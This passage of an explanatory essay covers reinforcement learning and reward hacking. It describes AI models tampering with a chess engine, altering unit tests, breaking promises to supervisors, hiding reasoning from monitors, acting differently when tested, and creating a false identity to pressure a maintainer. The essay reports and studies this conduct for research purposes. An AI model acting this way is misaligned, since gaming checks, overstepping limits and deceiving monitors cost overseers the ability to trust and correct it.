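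SPADE, tested with models of up to 30 billion parameters, scored on average 5.3 points higher than the best method with a fixed set of environments across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. On a test of tool-using agents, it raised the score by 13.9 points. Liu and colleagues found two additions critical: a memory of earlier environments, and documents from a large collection of training text for the setter to draw on. They explain that a setter without outside material has only the same knowledge as the solver, so it struggles to pose problems beyond that knowledge and can amplify their shared errors.

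### Experience and human text

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn mainly from its own actions and their consequences. High-quality human text is limited, and a model that imitates it has no direct way to discover what people do not yet know. Human ratings have a similar limit, since a person judging an untried plan may reject a good idea because it looks strange. Silver and Sutton want more of the reward to come from measured results. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

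The best precedents for training language models through self-play are the game programs TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero. But those programs could start from random play and use exact rules to determine the result, whereas the language models in these experiments all began with human text, and most practical tasks have no ready-made rules. Liu and colleagues report that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, so replacing human text with experience still requires human work.

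SPADE's reliance on documents is also a problem for the idea that experience can replace text. In a board game, two copies with the same knowledge can still learn something new, because the rules show which of them played better. A model that sets its own problems can do this only if something outside the model can check the answers. Even in GameSmith, most of the gain came from imitating a larger model and little came from the learner's own experience, though the self-play stage lasted only 200 steps.

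## Scoring without playing as intended: a boat race, chess and what trained systems pursue

The rules of a board game define exactly what counts as a win. In most other tasks, the reward measures something that usually accompanies what the designers want, as a piece advantage usually accompanied winning in Samuel's checkers program. A learner can then score well without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

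### The boat that did not finish

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect that aim.

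The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after being knocked over. It learned to turn in a large circle and hit all three just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' average.

As an invented example, suppose the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each, and a perfect race takes 100 seconds and earns 600 points. If a circle in the lagoon takes four seconds and earns 30 points, circling for 100 seconds earns 750. Finishing also ends the race, so the boat can't score any more points.

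DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners it made circling better than racing. One kind of shaping avoids this. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

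Suppose the potential is the percentage of the course completed and $\gamma$ is 1. Going from 30 to 40 per cent earns 10, and drifting back loses 10, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing from the round trip.

OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the boat from circling. Christiano and colleagues tried training agents with such feedback on Atari games the following year.

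### Chess on a computer the player can change

The boat agent could only steer, so it had to exploit the score from inside the game. Language models that act through a computer can also interfere with the game itself. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, told several models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of them did this instead of outplaying it.

For AlphaZero, the state is the position with a little history, and the actions are the legal moves. It searches only over those moves, so it cannot consider any other action. In Palisade's test, the state also included the software running the game, because what could happen next depended on it. The actions included anything the model could do on the computer, so the model was no longer limited to legal chess moves.

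Extra actions can't lower the best available result. If $A$ is the set of legal moves and $A^+$ also contains everything else the player can do, then

$$\max_{a \in A^+} Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of beating the engine on the board and a 50 per cent chance of getting the computer to record a win by interfering with the game. A policy that maximises recorded wins will interfere. A stronger engine widens the gap, because it lowers the chance of winning on the board but doesn't change the chance that interference works.

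Palisade found interference in 88 per cent of runs with OpenAI's o3, 36 per cent with o1-preview, and none with Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7, according to *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*. That post describes an independent re-run that also varied the instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs flagged in the re-run, with its two categories added together.

| Instruction | o3 | o1-preview |
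|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 38 |
| Do not cheat | 36 | 0 |
| Do not modify the board | 65 | 17 |
| Do not manipulate the environment | 55 | 4 |
| Win at all costs | 98 | 80 |

Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 Opus rarely tried to cheat unless told to win at all costs. With that instruction, their rates rose to 44 and 27 per cent respectively, while Claude 3.5 still did not cheat.

A recorded win was equally available under every instruction, so a system that pursued only a recorded win would have cheated about equally often in every row. The models responded to how people wanted them to win, though o3 did so unreliably. A plain request not to cheat worked better than a ban on a particular kind of cheating. The test cannot show what a training run would have reinforced, because it measured the behaviour of finished models and no training followed a win.

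### Reward hacking in the training of language models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that maximises a proxy for the intended objective while bypassing or damaging the objective itself. Such proxies include reward models and unit tests, which code can pass without working as intended.

Suppose a model solves a hard coding task properly in 5 per cent of its attempts and passes the tests with a trick in another 20 per cent. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, gives every passing answer in a group the same positive advantage, so four fifths of the answers it reinforces would be tricks.

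Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with a reward that depended only on unit tests. Both models learned to alter the tests instead of solving the tasks, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Models vary widely in how often they do this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tools and multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero was trained only by reinforcement learning with fixed checks, so its high rate fits the suspicion that such training encourages exploits. But models from different companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

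*EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding agents in an environment where cheating was easy, and found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model judge detected the clear cases well, and checking the code against extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several much higher results from 2026. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The coding company Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a solution inflates a test score, but it might be just what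 a user wants in ordinary work.

Prompts did less in one of METR's tests from 2025 than in the chess game:

| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5, which is consistent with 20 attempts per prompt. If the samples were that small, the ten-point differences may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

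It is also unclear whether the problem grows with ability. Rogero reports that stronger models do more reward hacking on some benchmarks, with exceptions for certain companies' models, and less on one benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to this when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests covered five models on cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.4's rate of cheating was 14.1 per cent. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* on a study that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

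### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on a coding test matters more if a model that learns to do it also misbehaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in November 2025 with the kind of reinforcement learning it uses in production. Rogero recounts that a model that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A model trained this way could therefore pass a test made up of ordinary conversations.

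*Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. The model may still exploit a faulty test, but it is following an instruction, so training does not reinforce cheating against people's wishes. Researchers do not fully understand why this helps. Later work has found gaps in the protection, and the Anthropic researchers recommended the method only alongside other defences.

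Making the tests harder to exploit usually reduces reward hacking. But when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Developers can also have a second model read the first model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of exploits, so such a monitor should catch many of them. However, if developers penalise the first model for what the monitor finds, it can learn to hide its reasoning and go on cheating.

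### Three meanings of "maximises reward"

The statement that a trained system maximises reward can mean three different things:

1. Training raises expected reward.
2. The trained system gets close to the most reward available.
3. The trained system itself aims at reward.

The easiest claim to support is that training raises expected reward. Policy gradient methods are designed to do this, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement on AIME is a typical result. Reward hacking is especially good evidence because the reward rises even though performance on the intended task does not. There are exceptions, such as SPIRAL's games, where training broke down without separate baselines.

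The claim that a trained system gets close to the most reward available is much stronger. DeepMind describes circling as the optimal policy for the boat's reward, but a score 20 per cent above that of human players shows only that the agent did better than people who were trying to race. On Seaquest, the Atari network scored far below the human expert, and KataGo lost most of its games to a weak adversary. If an exploit never occurs during training, the system won't learn it from the reward, however much reward the exploit would have brought.

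Testing whether a system aims at reward requires separating the reward from whatever usually accompanies it, which the boat race did not do. If the researchers had frozen the trained network and moved all the points to the finish line, the boat would almost certainly have kept circling, because the network could not read the new scoring rule when it chose its controls. Højmark and colleagues mention another agent, which researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right and kept doing so when that no longer led to the coin. Training had raised its reward without making either the coin or the reward its goal.

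### Turner's argument and the replies

Alex Turner generalised this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He called an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could do only one. For example, a reward optimiser rewarded for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argued that policy gradient methods such as PPO would not normally produce such an agent.

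In the policy gradient formula, the reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions that came before it. The network that chooses the actions doesn't have to represent reward. The matchbox machine MENACE gained beads after a win without aiming to gain them. Similarly, a network may come to pursue pizza, or running to the right, because it was doing so when the reward arrived.

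Critics replied that training searches for policies with high reward, regardless of how those policies work internally. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because what a training method selects for need not be what the trained policy pursues. Reward hacking, which others cited as proof that language models pursue reward, is also consistent with other goals. A model that writes code to satisfy particular tests would produce the same code whether it aimed to pass the tests, finish the task or please the user.

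A better objection is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. An Atari network starts with no concept of a score and would have to form one before it could pursue a high score. A language model can already reason about what a grader will check, and if that reasoning leads to reward, training reinforces it. Turner has since accepted this objection and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it.

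### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the question by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

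They applied the method to an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
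|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. Before it learned from any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate. So by default it acted as if finishing was what counted, and it became honest when it believed honesty earned the reward.

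The researchers also tested coding habits with no right answer, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Redwood's test-altering models were also more sensitive to the grader than the models they started from. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

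This is the best evidence so far that a trained system can aim at reward, and the honesty test comes close to Turner's criterion. In the right-hand column, the late version usually gave up the task to do what it believed the grader wanted. But Turner's definition requires a reliable preference, and the study covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only to achieve another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself.

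The measurement has weaknesses too. The researchers tested it on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests its results showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method.

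### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from human comparisons, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *Sock puppets* for Forbes Australia, reports that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In Field's summary, the worry is that training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

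Christiano's example was a Claude agent that UK government testers had given a challenge. It posted malicious code to a public site and, when the software's maintainer got in the way, created a false identity to pressure them. The incident shows how far a model may go to complete a task, but not that the model was after reward, because an agent that cared only about completing the task could have done the same.

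*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his remark that AI systems can notice when people are testing them, which is closer to the findings of Højmark and colleagues. He added that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. If so, a good result on a safety test may show how the model behaves when tested rather than how it usually behaves. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for only the next few generations of models.

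### Which goals a reward can express

Better graders can solve the problem only if a reward can express what people want. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, it can, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. Their proposal concerns what maximising reward would require. It does not imply that a trained system will come close to the maximum or aim at reward, so reward hacking neither supports nor refutes it.

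In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They start from a person's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on them. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. One can then always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it produces, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before.

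For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must meet one further condition. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ must multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if all these conditions hold, and the utility is then

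$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

A robot that should water two plants once each should water the right plant after the left one, and the left plant after the right one. Its preference between the plants therefore reverses depending on which it watered first, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference. Adding a record of which plants it has watered to the state solves the problem, just as a chess position must include whether the king has moved.

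Limits on an average cause more trouble. Suppose a robot taxi should earn as much as possible, provided that on average it does not use more battery than it charges. It can follow three plans or choose between two of them at random:

| Plan | Earnings | Change in battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 30 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| A or C, half the time each | 5 | +0.5 |
| B or C, half the time each | 15 | 0 |

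The owner prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But the owner prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, because both respect the limit and the first earns more. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing the same third option into both choices must not reverse a preference. A penalty on each unit of battery cannot reproduce both preferences, because it must exceed 20 for A to beat B, and then the mixture of A and C also beats the mixture of B and C.

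Aversion to risk can also mean that reward can't depend on the latest step alone. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If its owner dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on the earlier reward, so the state has to record it.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues on related grounds. They had argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of aims and different attitudes to risk, and had treated methods with several rewards as special cases. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent goals that a person can't compare. For instance, someone who can't rank justice against mercy is not indifferent between them, but a single reward must score one higher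 or both the same.

These objections do not apply to the boat race. The goal of finishing ahead of the other boats meets all the conditions, and a reward of +1 for winning would have expressed it. The researchers used the game's score because they thought it amounted to the same thing.
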